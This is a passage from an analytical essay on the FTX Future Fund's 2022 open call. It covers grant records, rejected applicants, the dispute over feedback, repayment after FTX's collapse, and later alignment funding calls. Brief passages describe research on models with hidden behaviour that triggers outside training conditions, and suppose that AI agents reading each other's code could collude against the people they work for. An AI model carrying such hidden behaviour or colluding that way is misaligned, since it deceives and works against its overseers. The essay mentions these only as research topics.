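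The clearest examples of large sums going to well-known organisations are staff-led grants made outside the open call. Fortune reported that the fund gave $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement, and $15 million to Longview, a philanthropic adviser. MacAskill and Beckstead were both advisers to Longview, according to its website. Together, the two grants exceeded the $27 million that all 69 winners of the open call received. An unknown AI safety applicant had a better chance of competing on equal terms in the open call than for staff-led grants like these.

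### Gaps in the grant records

The two AI grants missing from the table were probably small. The fund's $5 million total must have been less than $5.5 million before rounding. If that total includes all 13 identified grants, the other two were worth less than $300,000 together.

The fund could reasonably have counted several grants on its public list either under AI or elsewhere. EffiSciences received $135,000 to promote research on AI safety, biosecurity and climate change among French students and academics. James Lin received $190,000 so that a technology publication could take on undergraduates to write about AI safety and other subjects. The fund could also have counted Christian's book under "values and reflective processes", or Hrosso's project under epistemic institutions. Without those two grants, the identified total would be about $4.7 million, which also rounds to $5 million.

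By June, the fund had made 94 open-call and staff-led grants, but only 66 of them were on its public list in late July. Small grants were especially likely to be missing. The fund reported making nine grants of less than $50,000 through these two routes, but the list included only one, for $7,500. One or both of the unidentified AI grants could have been among the missing eight.

The list of regrants was less complete. In late July it had 46 entries, about 20 of them for AI safety, but in June the fund had reported 60 AI regrants. The smallest regrant listed in any area was $25,000, so the list omitted the grants of $3,000 to $20,000 that students received.

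The public list also left out six of the 11 regrants of at least $500,000 that the Future Fund reported. The 11 totalled $23 million and the five listed were worth $9.5 million, so the six unnamed recipients received about $13.5 million between them. At least some of the missing money was for AI, because the listed AI regrants and the small student grants together fall well short of $11 million.

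The most important omission for AI safety is the staff-led grant of about $5 million, roughly as much as the open call's whole AI budget. No AI grant of that size was on the public list. The staff also left it out when they described five of their largest grants in June, though they included $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong. The fund may have had a good reason, such as a recipient's request for privacy, but the public grants still leave out about a quarter of what the fund said it had spent on AI by June.

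The records also changed over time. The fund expected to make another $25 million of grants soon after the June update, so a list from July can include awards that the June figures do not. The $470,000 health security grant to Charity Entrepreneurship later disappeared from the website, so a list from a single date may omit a grant the fund had announced. The July list shows that Manifold Markets received $500,000 for a charity prediction market, separate from its $1 million regrant, so the fund probably did accept a proposal from the company through the open call.

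These amounts are awards, and recipients may not have received the full sum. Fortune reported that when the fund's team resigned in November, they believed the fund would be unable to honour many of its grants.

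## The applicants who were turned away

The Future Fund rejected more than 1,600 applications to its open call. It kept those applications private and gave a breakdown by subject only for its grants, so outsiders don't know how many of the rejected proposals concerned AI or why the fund rejected them. The surviving evidence consists of the fund's general complaints, a few applicants' accounts, and a long argument in May 2022 about whether the fund should have given people reasons.

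### What the fund disliked

Staff could quickly reject most applications because they had little to do with the fund's goals. Beckstead and colleagues wrote in June that many seemed to fit one of the fund's areas only artificially. For example, the maker of a general education app might have presented it as a way of "empowering exceptional people".

Even applicants with a suitable subject were often too vague. One of the staff's most common complaints was that proposals were not "action-oriented enough". The staff found first drafts and prototypes much more interesting than abstract descriptions. Someone who wanted to build a forecasting website, for example, would have done better to send a rough version than to explain why forecasts matter.

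The fund's instructions may have caused some of this vagueness. The form asked for a 100-word description. In the comments under the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues, an applicant asked about length limits, and Beckstead replied that there were none but asked for brief answers. Applicants could attach further documents, but a newcomer might reasonably have taken the request for brevity seriously.

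Some AI safety applicants could meet the demand for prototypes more easily than others. Someone planning a course could attach the first lesson, and someone planning experiments on language models could attach early results. A mathematician new to alignment theory might have had nothing to show, because the first task is often to find a question precise enough to work on. The fund's largest known AI grant from the call was for alignment theory, so it did not treat having nothing to show as disqualifying.

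The staff also wanted people in effective altruism to propose work that was "less meta and more object-level". Object-level work, such as an experiment on deceptive language models, tackles a problem directly. Meta work, such as a training camp for future AI safety researchers, supports the people or organisations that tackle it. The fund still supported meta work, as nearly half of its known AI safety grants from the call paid for training, outreach or writing.

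The staff did not say how many proposals were artificial, vague or too meta, and one proposal could have been all three. Their complaints are also little help in explaining why the fund rejected roughly 280 applications that first readers had thought deserved a close look. An AI safety proposal in that group may have had none of these faults and been rejected because the specialists doubted its method or the staff thought its budget too high.

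The number of rejected AI proposals can only be guessed. It would be about 70 if AI proposals were funded as often as applications that deserved a close look, and about 350 if they were funded at the call's overall rate.

### Public accounts of rejection

On 10 May, a commenter called AndreaM predicted under Beckstead's post that more rejected applicants would publish their applications in the following months if they saw few downsides. Only six unsuccessful applicants are known to have described their experience publicly, and none of them is known to have proposed work on AI safety. Rejected AI safety applicants may have described their experience elsewhere, on personal websites or social media.

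A commenter called nickk gave the most detailed account of a rejected application, under the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues. Nickk had asked for €400,000, as a combination of grant and investment, for a tool to help organisations increase their social impact and communicate about it. Nickk was "gutted" by the rejection and did not mention being given a reason. Another applicant, karger, had submitted two proposals and received a rejection notice that did not identify either. Karger asked whether one was still under consideration, but got no answer in the thread. Peter Elam, the rejected applicant who had praised the fund's lack of red tape, did not describe his project.

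LibreTranslate is a machine-translation project whose only connection to AI safety was that it used AI. In *Applying for grants*, a discussion on its community forum, someone thought applying could be worthwhile because the fund was giving away a lot of money "with a focus on AI". Another participant offered to fill in the form, and the group later reported that it had not received a grant. The fund's stated interest was the safe development of AI, which is much narrower than AI in general.

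The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, was unusually open about its unsuccessful applications. Its *Unsuccessful applications* lists the Future Fund, Sloan and a regranting programme that Clearer Thinking ran with FTX money. It also published its full proposal online, under the title *FTX Future Fund (for further funding; unsuccessful)*. The words "further funding" suggest that it already had some money when it approached the Future Fund, and it may have made this request outside the open call. The Unjournal also recorded successful applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and to a programme it labelled "ACX/LTFF".

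The sixth applicant wanted to work full-time on building an effective altruism community in one city, and was the only one of the six to report a reason. The fund passed the application to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which it said was better equipped to evaluate it. The applicant thought this was fair. The Infrastructure Fund interviewed the applicant in early April and rejected the application on 15 April.

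These six people and organisations are not a representative sample of the rejected applicants. The Unjournal risked little by publishing its rejection, because other funders had backed the project. An AI safety researcher without a salary, who might need to approach the Long-Term Future Fund next, had more reason to keep quiet. Tee, a commenter who worked with project leaders, said that some hesitated even to contact funders because they feared for their reputations. But people with a grievance may be especially keen to post about it. These accounts are therefore not enough to establish whether the fund tended to turn away a particular kind of AI safety applicant.

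A funder can reveal more about its rejections without naming applicants. In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the Long-Term Future Fund later published fictionalised versions of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected, to show donors what more money would pay for. One requested $60,000 for six months of independent AI safety research. The researcher would study what language models understand about time, train models with hidden behaviour that appears only when conditions differ from those in training, and test ways to prevent it. Such examples can show readers roughly how good a proposal must be. The Future Fund could have done the same with its borderline applications, though this request would have been below its $100,000 minimum.

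### Why applicants wanted reasons

The fund's website said that it usually gave applicants no feedback because its team was small, according to a line Hoyer quoted three days before the deadline in *All of Steen Hoyer's Comments + Replies*. Hoyer, who had submitted a proposal on someone else's behalf, thought this made "total sense" and asked only whether the fund would tell unsuccessful applicants that it was not interested. The fund had also said that it expected to ask some applicants to revise and resubmit, but its June statistics did not include a figure for this.

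Most applicants got a decision, but a few could not tell whether they had been rejected or overlooked. Kris Reiser was still waiting for a result in early June. On 4 July, Reiser commented on the June update by Beckstead and colleagues to ask whether silence meant rejection. Reiser did not expect feedback and just wanted to "close the chapter". The automatic confirmation had come from an address that did not accept replies. Ramakrishnan sent Reiser a private message the next day.

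In a comment on Beckstead's post, Tee complained about how unexplained decisions affected people who already ran projects. Tee described established organisations that had received nothing, or far less than they had requested. Their backers then wanted to know what this implied about the project's quality and its leader's ability, and the leaders had no answer. Tee feared that some people would abandon useful work or leave effective altruism, and said that many were struggling to understand how much merit counted in funding decisions.

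Tee named no organisations, so the extent of the problem is unclear, but the mechanism is plausible. When a small charity turns down a project, the project's leader can tell backers that the charity didn't have enough money. That explanation is unconvincing when the funder has said it could spend up to $1 billion in a year, so backers are more likely to take the rejection as a judgement on the project.

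Reading much into a rejection would often have been a mistake. The fund rejected 82% of the applications that its first readers thought deserved a close look, so even promising projects were usually turned down. But the fund did not publish that figure until the end of June. Releasing it with the decisions would have taken almost no effort and given project leaders something to show their backers.

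Ferenc Huszár, who had doubted that the fund could judge so many proposals well in two weeks, also thought it was wasting information. He said its reviewers had already identified weaknesses and alternative opportunities that applicants might have missed, and that with a little more work their notes could become useful advice. He proposed hiring someone to follow the decisions and write the feedback. He acknowledged that the fund had not promised feedback, but said that rejecting applicants without giving them anything to learn from, or even disagree with, caused unnecessary resentment.

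### The cost of explaining decisions

Beckstead accepted that rejection without an explanation could be frustrating and confusing, especially from a funder with such large resources. But he said that giving feedback to everyone who wanted it would take a lot of time, which the staff needed for making prompt decisions, regranting, hiring and reviewing their work so far. He said it would need "an innovative approach".

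Bankman-Fried went further, writing that constructive feedback on thousands of applications was impossible and that the fund had to either make no grants or accept that most applicants would get little feedback. This was a false choice, since the fund could have made slightly fewer grants or given very short reasons. Beckstead's more modest claim is easier to defend, because at half an hour each, explanations for about 1,630 rejected applications would have taken 815 hours, or roughly 20 weeks of full-time work for one person.

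Beckstead was reluctant to hire someone to write feedback. The fund's first employees would shape its culture for years, so he wanted to choose them slowly, and the existing team would have had to supervise the new person closely to keep the feedback good enough. Robert Wiblin agreed in a comment, adding that anyone who could write helpful feedback could spend the same hours assessing more proposals. He would rather have a 20% chance of funding without feedback than a 10% chance with it. His comparison implies that feedback would halve the number of grants, which might be true of long explanations and correspondence but is very unlikely for a sentence or two.

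Beckstead also worried that angry applicants might use badly worded feedback to embarrass the fund on Twitter or threaten to sue. The risk from any one explanation was small, but the fund would be sending more than 1,600. If one in 1,000 led to a public row or a legal threat, the chance of at least one incident would be about 80%. Beckstead suspected that this was why many well-intentioned employers and large funders also gave no reasons. Wiblin expected about one person in 100, or 16 people, to get angry and cause trouble.

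A high chance of one incident is a weak reason to withhold feedback unless the incident would be serious. Most angry tweets do little harm to a foundation. A lawsuit would be worse, but neither man gave an example of a rejected applicant suing a funder over feedback.

### Standard reasons and prewritten text

Khorton, who regularly gave feedback to groups of more than 80 people, thought Wiblin was attacking a proposal that few people had made. Khorton suggested a handful of standard replies. The fund could tell some applicants that their project appeared to be outside its scope and link to what it did fund. It could tell others that their project was in scope but that the fund lacked confidence in a particular part, such as the founding team or the theory of change (how the work would lead to the intended result). It would add that another funder might be interested and that they could improve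 that section and apply again. The fund might also have a third reply for especially bad ideas.

John Maxwell described a similar system at Triplebyte, a company that interviewed software engineers for jobs. As an interviewer there, Maxwell ticked boxes during the interview for faults such as poor use of a debugger, a tool for finding errors in code. The candidate's email then automatically included a prewritten paragraph about each fault, with links to helpful reading. Every candidate received feedback, however badly the interview had gone, and Maxwell said fears of lawsuits and public rows had proved greatly exaggerated.

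Choosing each applicant's reason from a set of prewritten paragraphs would largely have met the objection about time. Maxwell estimated that it would take an extra 30 seconds per person once the paragraphs existed, or about 14 hours for all the fund's rejected applicants. First readers were already marking each application out of ten, so they could have ticked a reason at the same time. Wiblin conceded that choosing the main reason from a list was "probably fine/good". The fund would also have had to deal with replies from people who disputed the reason, but it could have said in advance that it would not answer them.

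Prewritten text would also have reduced the legal risk, because a lawyer could check a few pages once and tired reviewers would not have to improvise. Maxwell thought that anyone who posted such an email on Twitter would get bored replies from people who had received the same one. But a founder could still take great offence at a paragraph about a weak founding team, even one carefully written by a lawyer, and an email from a fund backed by a famous billionaire would attract more attention than one from Triplebyte.

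Charles He, who had explained the cap on university overheads, warned that quick feedback might lead more applicants to learn the categories and concentrate on moving from "reject" to "revise and resubmit" instead of improving their projects. The fund was already complaining about proposals that fitted its areas artificially, and some applicants told "out of scope" might have learned to disguise their next proposal better. He also argued that an unexplained rejection would not hurt very strong founders, and that people in effective altruism could get advice through their relationships with funders. That was little help to the outsiders the open call was supposed to reach.

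The reasons given to applicants could also be inaccurate. Triplebyte's interviewers watched candidates work, whereas the fund's readers may have spent only a few minutes on a weak proposal. If a reader misunderstood an unfamiliar approach to alignment, the applicant would receive the wrong reason. Maxwell responded to this kind of worry by saying that applicants invent their own explanations anyway, and that most of those he had heard were very cynical, so the fund's reasons only had to be better than those. This is mostly persuasive, although a researcher is more likely to abandon a good idea because of an official reason than because of a private guess. A wrong reason would at least show the applicant that the reader had misunderstood the proposal.

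Standard replies would have been least useful to borderline applicants, whose plans staff had often debated at length. Beckstead could imagine a partly standardised process for people who wanted feedback and had very nearly won a grant. Even if all of the roughly 280 unsuccessful applicants who had deserved a close look had asked for feedback, half an hour each would have taken one person 140 hours, or three and a half weeks. That seems manageable for a fund that planned to spend at least $100 million a year, and it would have helped the people most likely to return with a better proposal.

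Tee preferred to give more detailed feedback to established effective altruist organisations and promising individuals than to other applicants. This would have directly helped the leaders whose backers were asking questions, and it would have involved few cases. But it would have given the most help to people the fund already knew, and an unknown researcher with a better proposal might have received only a standard paragraph.

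With a list of reasons to tick, the fund could also have published the totals for each area of interest, a benefit nobody in the discussion mentioned. The totals would have shown how many AI proposals it rejected as vague, off-topic or technically doubtful, without identifying any applicant.

Beckstead promised to take the discussion into account the next time the fund held an open call. The staff's June list of possible changes to the process did not include feedback, and the team resigned in November without holding a second call.

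## What later outcomes and later calls can show

A grant from the open call could help a project only if the money arrived. The Future Fund decided most applications in the spring of 2022 and its team resigned in November, so it had about seven months to pay the winners. Its public lists recorded awards but not payments, and a news report from that November, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, said it was unclear how much of the $132 million awarded by June the fund had distributed.

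### Payment and recovery

*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the collapse left some researchers without money they had been promised and others trying to repay grants before a court could order them to. Cornell and Cambridge did not answer Howcroft's questions, so it is unclear whether Lionel Levine's $1.5 million, the open call's largest known AI grant, or Gabriel Recchia's $380,000 reached their universities in full.

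Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had won $158,000 from the fund to study the philosophy of computer science but had received none of it by November. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none and left the next day. Howcroft did not say which of the fund's programmes had made the award. A rejection in the spring might have been better for him, because he would have known to look for other money before he enrolled in October.

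Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order recipients to return payments made in the 90 days before a company files for bankruptcy (here, after about 13 August 2022). A payment the fund made to a university in May would have fallen outside that period, although the law also lets a bankruptcy estate challenge some older payments on other grounds. In February 2023, FTX asked everyone who had received money from its bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, but did not mention the Future Fund. By April, about a dozen of the fund's grantees, with between $100,000 and $2 million each, had contacted the lawyer Mark Felger. He said that none he had spoken to had received a formal demand.

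The FTX estate did later demand that recipients return donations. *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post by a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team, summarises a court-appointed examiner's findings. The estate's lawyers worked from a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies, starting with the largest. Without suing anyone, they collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits, an average of just under $1.4 million. They concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth, but the legal team member knew of many people with grants below $50,000 who had received letters. The 13 known AI safety grants from the open call were all for at least $100,000, so their recipients could not assume that the grants were too small for the estate to pursue.

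The estate had two years to file claims. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, another EA Forum post, that period ended in November 2024, apparently without an extension. Grantees the estate had not sued by then were probably safe from claims, unless they had signed an agreement to pause the time limit. A commenter from New Zealand warned that other countries' laws might allow claims for longer, and planned to wait six years to be certain. Another commenter gave all of a small grant to charity after the deadline passed.

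The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the clearest case of an AI safety organisation repaying its grant, though nothing shows that the grant came through the open call. ARC's *Funding from FTX* records that ARC set the money aside and had returned it to the estate by 2024, minus legal and administrative costs. ARC found the decision easy because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started. Many winners of the open call would fit that description, since the fund had designed the call to start new projects.

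### Lionel Levine's later work

Levine has stayed in AI safety. In December 2024 he and Hess published a paper that bears directly on alignment theory, the subject of Levine's grant. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) measures how far a set of probability estimates is from obeying the laws of probability.

Suppose that signals inside a language model suggest an 80% chance that a statement is true and a 40% chance that it is false. The two figures should add up to 100%. Hess and Levine measure incoherence as the distance between the original pair and the closest pair that does. If distance is measured by squared differences, the closest pair is 70% and 30%.

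The correction improves the forecast whether the statement is true or false. If the penalty for each estimate is its squared error, the correction lowers the pair's total penalty from 0.20 to 0.18 when the statement is true and from 1.00 to 0.98 when it is false. Hess and Levine drew on a theorem by Predd and colleagues, who proved that the same holds for any number of related events and for every scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts.

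This work relates to alignment because a language model sometimes produces statements that its internal state marks as false, for instance because the prompt contained falsehoods. Other researchers had already trained a probe, a simple function that reads the model's internal state, to find a signal that treats a statement and its opposite consistently. Hess and Levine proposed using several probes and many related statements, so that a signal would have to satisfy more of the laws of probability before anyone called it a belief. Their proposal is close to Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem behind the open call's grant to Prometheus Science Bowl.

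But consistency is not enough, because a probe might find a perfectly coherent signal for what a typical reader would believe, which could differ from what the model represents as true. The paper also only proposed using its methods on language models, and illustrated them on the much simpler task of guessing a hidden letter.

Levine said Open Philanthropy partly supported the paper. Its grant to Cornell was less than a quarter of what the Future Fund had awarded. The paper is therefore better evidence that the Future Fund picked someone who would do alignment research than that the Future Fund's money paid for any such research.

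In much of his other work, he has tried to bring mathematicians into the field. He gave a talk on the subject at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge in October 2024, and Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course for 2026–27, lists the notes from his Cornell course. In September 2026 he published a long survey, *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), with a public collection of open problems. Each part covers one branch of mathematics and ends with at least one problem that a mathematician could attempt without experience in AI safety.

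One of these problems concerns two programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even though each needs a proof about the other, because a theorem in logic implies that both can find the proof. The original FairBot has unlimited time to search. Levine asks how long a proof a more practical version must be able to consider before cooperation begins. AI agents that could read each other's code might use such methods to keep agreements, or to collude against the people they work for.

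Levine presents the survey as an invitation, and most of its theorems are other people's. Still, the fund had been pleased to see an established mathematician take up alignment, and four years later he was recruiting others, which is about as good an outcome as the staff could have hoped for by 2026. It may take much longer to find out whether any of this work will make an AI system safer. This is also only one case, and the other 12 AI grants included a book, a training camp and a student competition, whose results would look quite different.

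### SecureBio and Apollo Academic Surveys

Some of the open call's grantees outside AI had more tangible plans. SecureBio, for example, won $1.2 million for work that included an early warning system for pandemics. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records a grant of $4 million over three years in November 2024, and another of $3.43 million for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, partly to expand its sequencing of genetic material. The two grants totaled about six times the Future Fund's award, and they show that at least the monitoring part of the plan went ahead.

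The evidence of payment is better for Apollo Academic Surveys, which won $250,000. Chris Said, a data scientist, manages the surveys with academics from each field. The project describes itself as "originally funded" by the Future Fund, so it probably received at least some of the money. An EA Forum entry lists $250,000 as received by July 2022, but its source is the Future Fund's list of awards, which doesn't confirm that the fund had paid.

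The fund believed that its project ideas list had shaped Apollo. Apollo names the University of Chicago's survey of economists as its inspiration. The fund's list had cited the same survey as a model, so Said could have got the idea from the survey, the list, or both.

An outsider can check whether Apollo has published a survey or SecureBio has sequenced a sample, but alignment theory has no comparable test. A reviewer in 2026 would therefore find it easier to call a biosecurity grant a success, even if an alignment theory grant had been the better choice.

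### Why these cases cannot prove that the fund chose well

Nobody has followed the applicants the fund rejected, so nobody knows whether the winners did better work than they did. The winners easiest to find in 2026 are the ones who kept going, so a search for outcomes will tend to miss the failures.

FTX's collapse makes even the winners' outcomes hard to interpret. Some may have received and kept their grants, while others had to return them or never received them. If an unpaid project succeeded with someone else's money, the fund judged it well but did not cause its success, and if it closed, that may not reflect its quality. Later support from Open Philanthropy, which both Levine and SecureBio received, is also hard to interpret because Open Philanthropy shared a worldview and advisers with the Future Fund.

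Researchers could also, in principle, estimate how much the money mattered by comparing winners who had been paid before the collapse with those who had not. The fund had approved both groups, and whether it had paid a winner by November depended partly on timing and paperwork unrelated to the project's merit. Kettnaker's case suggests that the money mattered a great deal for some people.

The comparison would need a list of payments. It would also have to account for individuals probably being easier to pay than universities, whose administrators had struggled to establish who the funder was. It would measure how much money helped the projects the fund liked, but not whether the fund liked the right ones.

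### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from an international group of funders that included the AI company Anthropic. By the time the project announced its first grants in 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports the results of the first round. The round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and invited 101 applicants to submit full applications. They then worked with these applicants on their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals in depth, a moderation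 board also considered them, and 60 received grants.

Applicants had a good reason to make the extra effort at this second stage, since about 59% of those who reached it succeeded. At the Future Fund, 18% of the applications that deserved a close look succeeded. If a first application takes five hours and a full one takes 40, the Alignment Project's applicants would have spent about 8,000 hours altogether, compared with the 32,000 needed for all 800 to write full applications. The Future Fund's 1,700 applicants would have spent roughly the same total at five hours each, but AISI's reviewers would have had 101 detailed plans to read, while the Future Fund's staff debated their borderline cases with much less information.

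The 60 projects came from fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, were to study with colleagues how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Part of their work concerned what a system should remember. A developer can make an AI system forget a conversation, which an employer can't do to an employee, so developers can influence a system's behaviour in ways that people can't influence each other.

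Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford proposed to test a new optimiser, a procedure that adjusts a model during training. Many versions of a model can fit the same training data, and developers can't easily predict which one they will get. The new optimiser follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards a safer version. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, received support for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

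AISI chose to publicise these examples, so they may be more eminent than the rest. But they include established scholars who brought the tools of another discipline to alignment, as Levine had.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety, and more if the applications were good enough. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, with stars marking the funder's favourites and daggers marking areas where the funder would be hard to impress. A separate guide explained what it wanted in each area and gave examples of suitable projects. The Future Fund had described a project in a paragraph and left applicants to work out the rest.

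The narrower terms disadvantaged some research, because projects had to study language models or produce insights that could plausibly apply to them. A mathematician who wanted to study why models generalise would have fitted well, but one with an entirely new approach to aligning superintelligent systems would have found that topic marked with a dagger. Levine's work on probes would probably have qualified more easily than a proposal about FairBot.

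Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks. It invited promising applicants to send a full proposal, preferably within six weeks, and aimed to decide about two months after that. The process could take nearly four months for those invited, but the others could expect an answer within two weeks, as the Future Fund had hoped to give most of its applicants.

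The funder asked some applicants to "revise and resubmit", and the form stayed open for three months after the April deadline so that they could. The funder kept its 10% cap on universities' overheads, but said that where a university's standard rate was a problem, it might be able to make the grant as a gift if the university charged no overheads on gifts.

Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million, and the call also covered small sums for computing. The published terms don't give the number of applications or awards, so the share funded is unknown.

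### Comparing the calls

| | Future Fund, 2022 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ten areas, including AI | 21 areas of technical AI safety | AI alignment |
| First stage | Form with a 100-word description | 300-word expression of interest | Initial application |
| Later stages | Expert review if needed | Full proposal, then a call or longer discussion | Full proposal, expert review and moderation board |
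| Time | 14 days for most decisions | Two weeks, then about two months after a full proposal | At least five months from launch to announcement |
| Applications | More than 1,700 | Unknown | More than 800 |
| Funded | 69 (4%) | Unknown | 60 (at most 7.5%) |
| Feedback | Usually none | Some invitations to revise | Help for shortlisted applicants |

A call for alignment research would attract fewer off-topic proposals than the Future Fund's did, so the Alignment Project's higher acceptance rate doesn't show that its standards were lower. The Future Fund's acceptance rate for AI proposals alone would be a fairer comparison, but it is unknown. If 200 of its applications concerned AI, that rate would match the Alignment Project's 7.5%.

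A funder's acceptance rate can vary widely depending on which applications it counts. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the Long-Term Future Fund had accepted 50% of applications since January 2022, excluding those it rejected without full consideration, or 37.4% including them. Both rates are far above the Future Fund's, but the Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, averaging about $37,000, and a funder can more easily approve a few months' salary than a new organisation.

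AISI's help for shortlisted applicants would also have raised its success rate at the second stage, because some weak plans improved before the reviewers saw them. The resulting projects may be better too, but it is too early to tell. Like the Future Fund, AISI would find it hard to show that its rejected applicants would have achieved less.

The 466 institutions do not prove that the Future Fund could have reached more newcomers with a narrower call or a longer deadline. AI was far more prominent by 2025, and many more academics had reason to be interested in its safety. A government institute may also have given universities reassurance that a new foundation with unclear paperwork could not.

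Other funders have kept their calls narrow. The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals on specific subjects such as cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports 11 grants worth more than $5 million, about as much as the Future Fund had given to 15 AI projects through its open call.

The amount of money available has changed even more than the procedures. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, with faster decisions and a new programme for ambitious projects. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about 70 times what the open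 call had awarded for AI. A funder with more money can approve proposals that a poorer one would have to refuse, so its acceptance rate could rise even if its applicants and judgement stayed the same.
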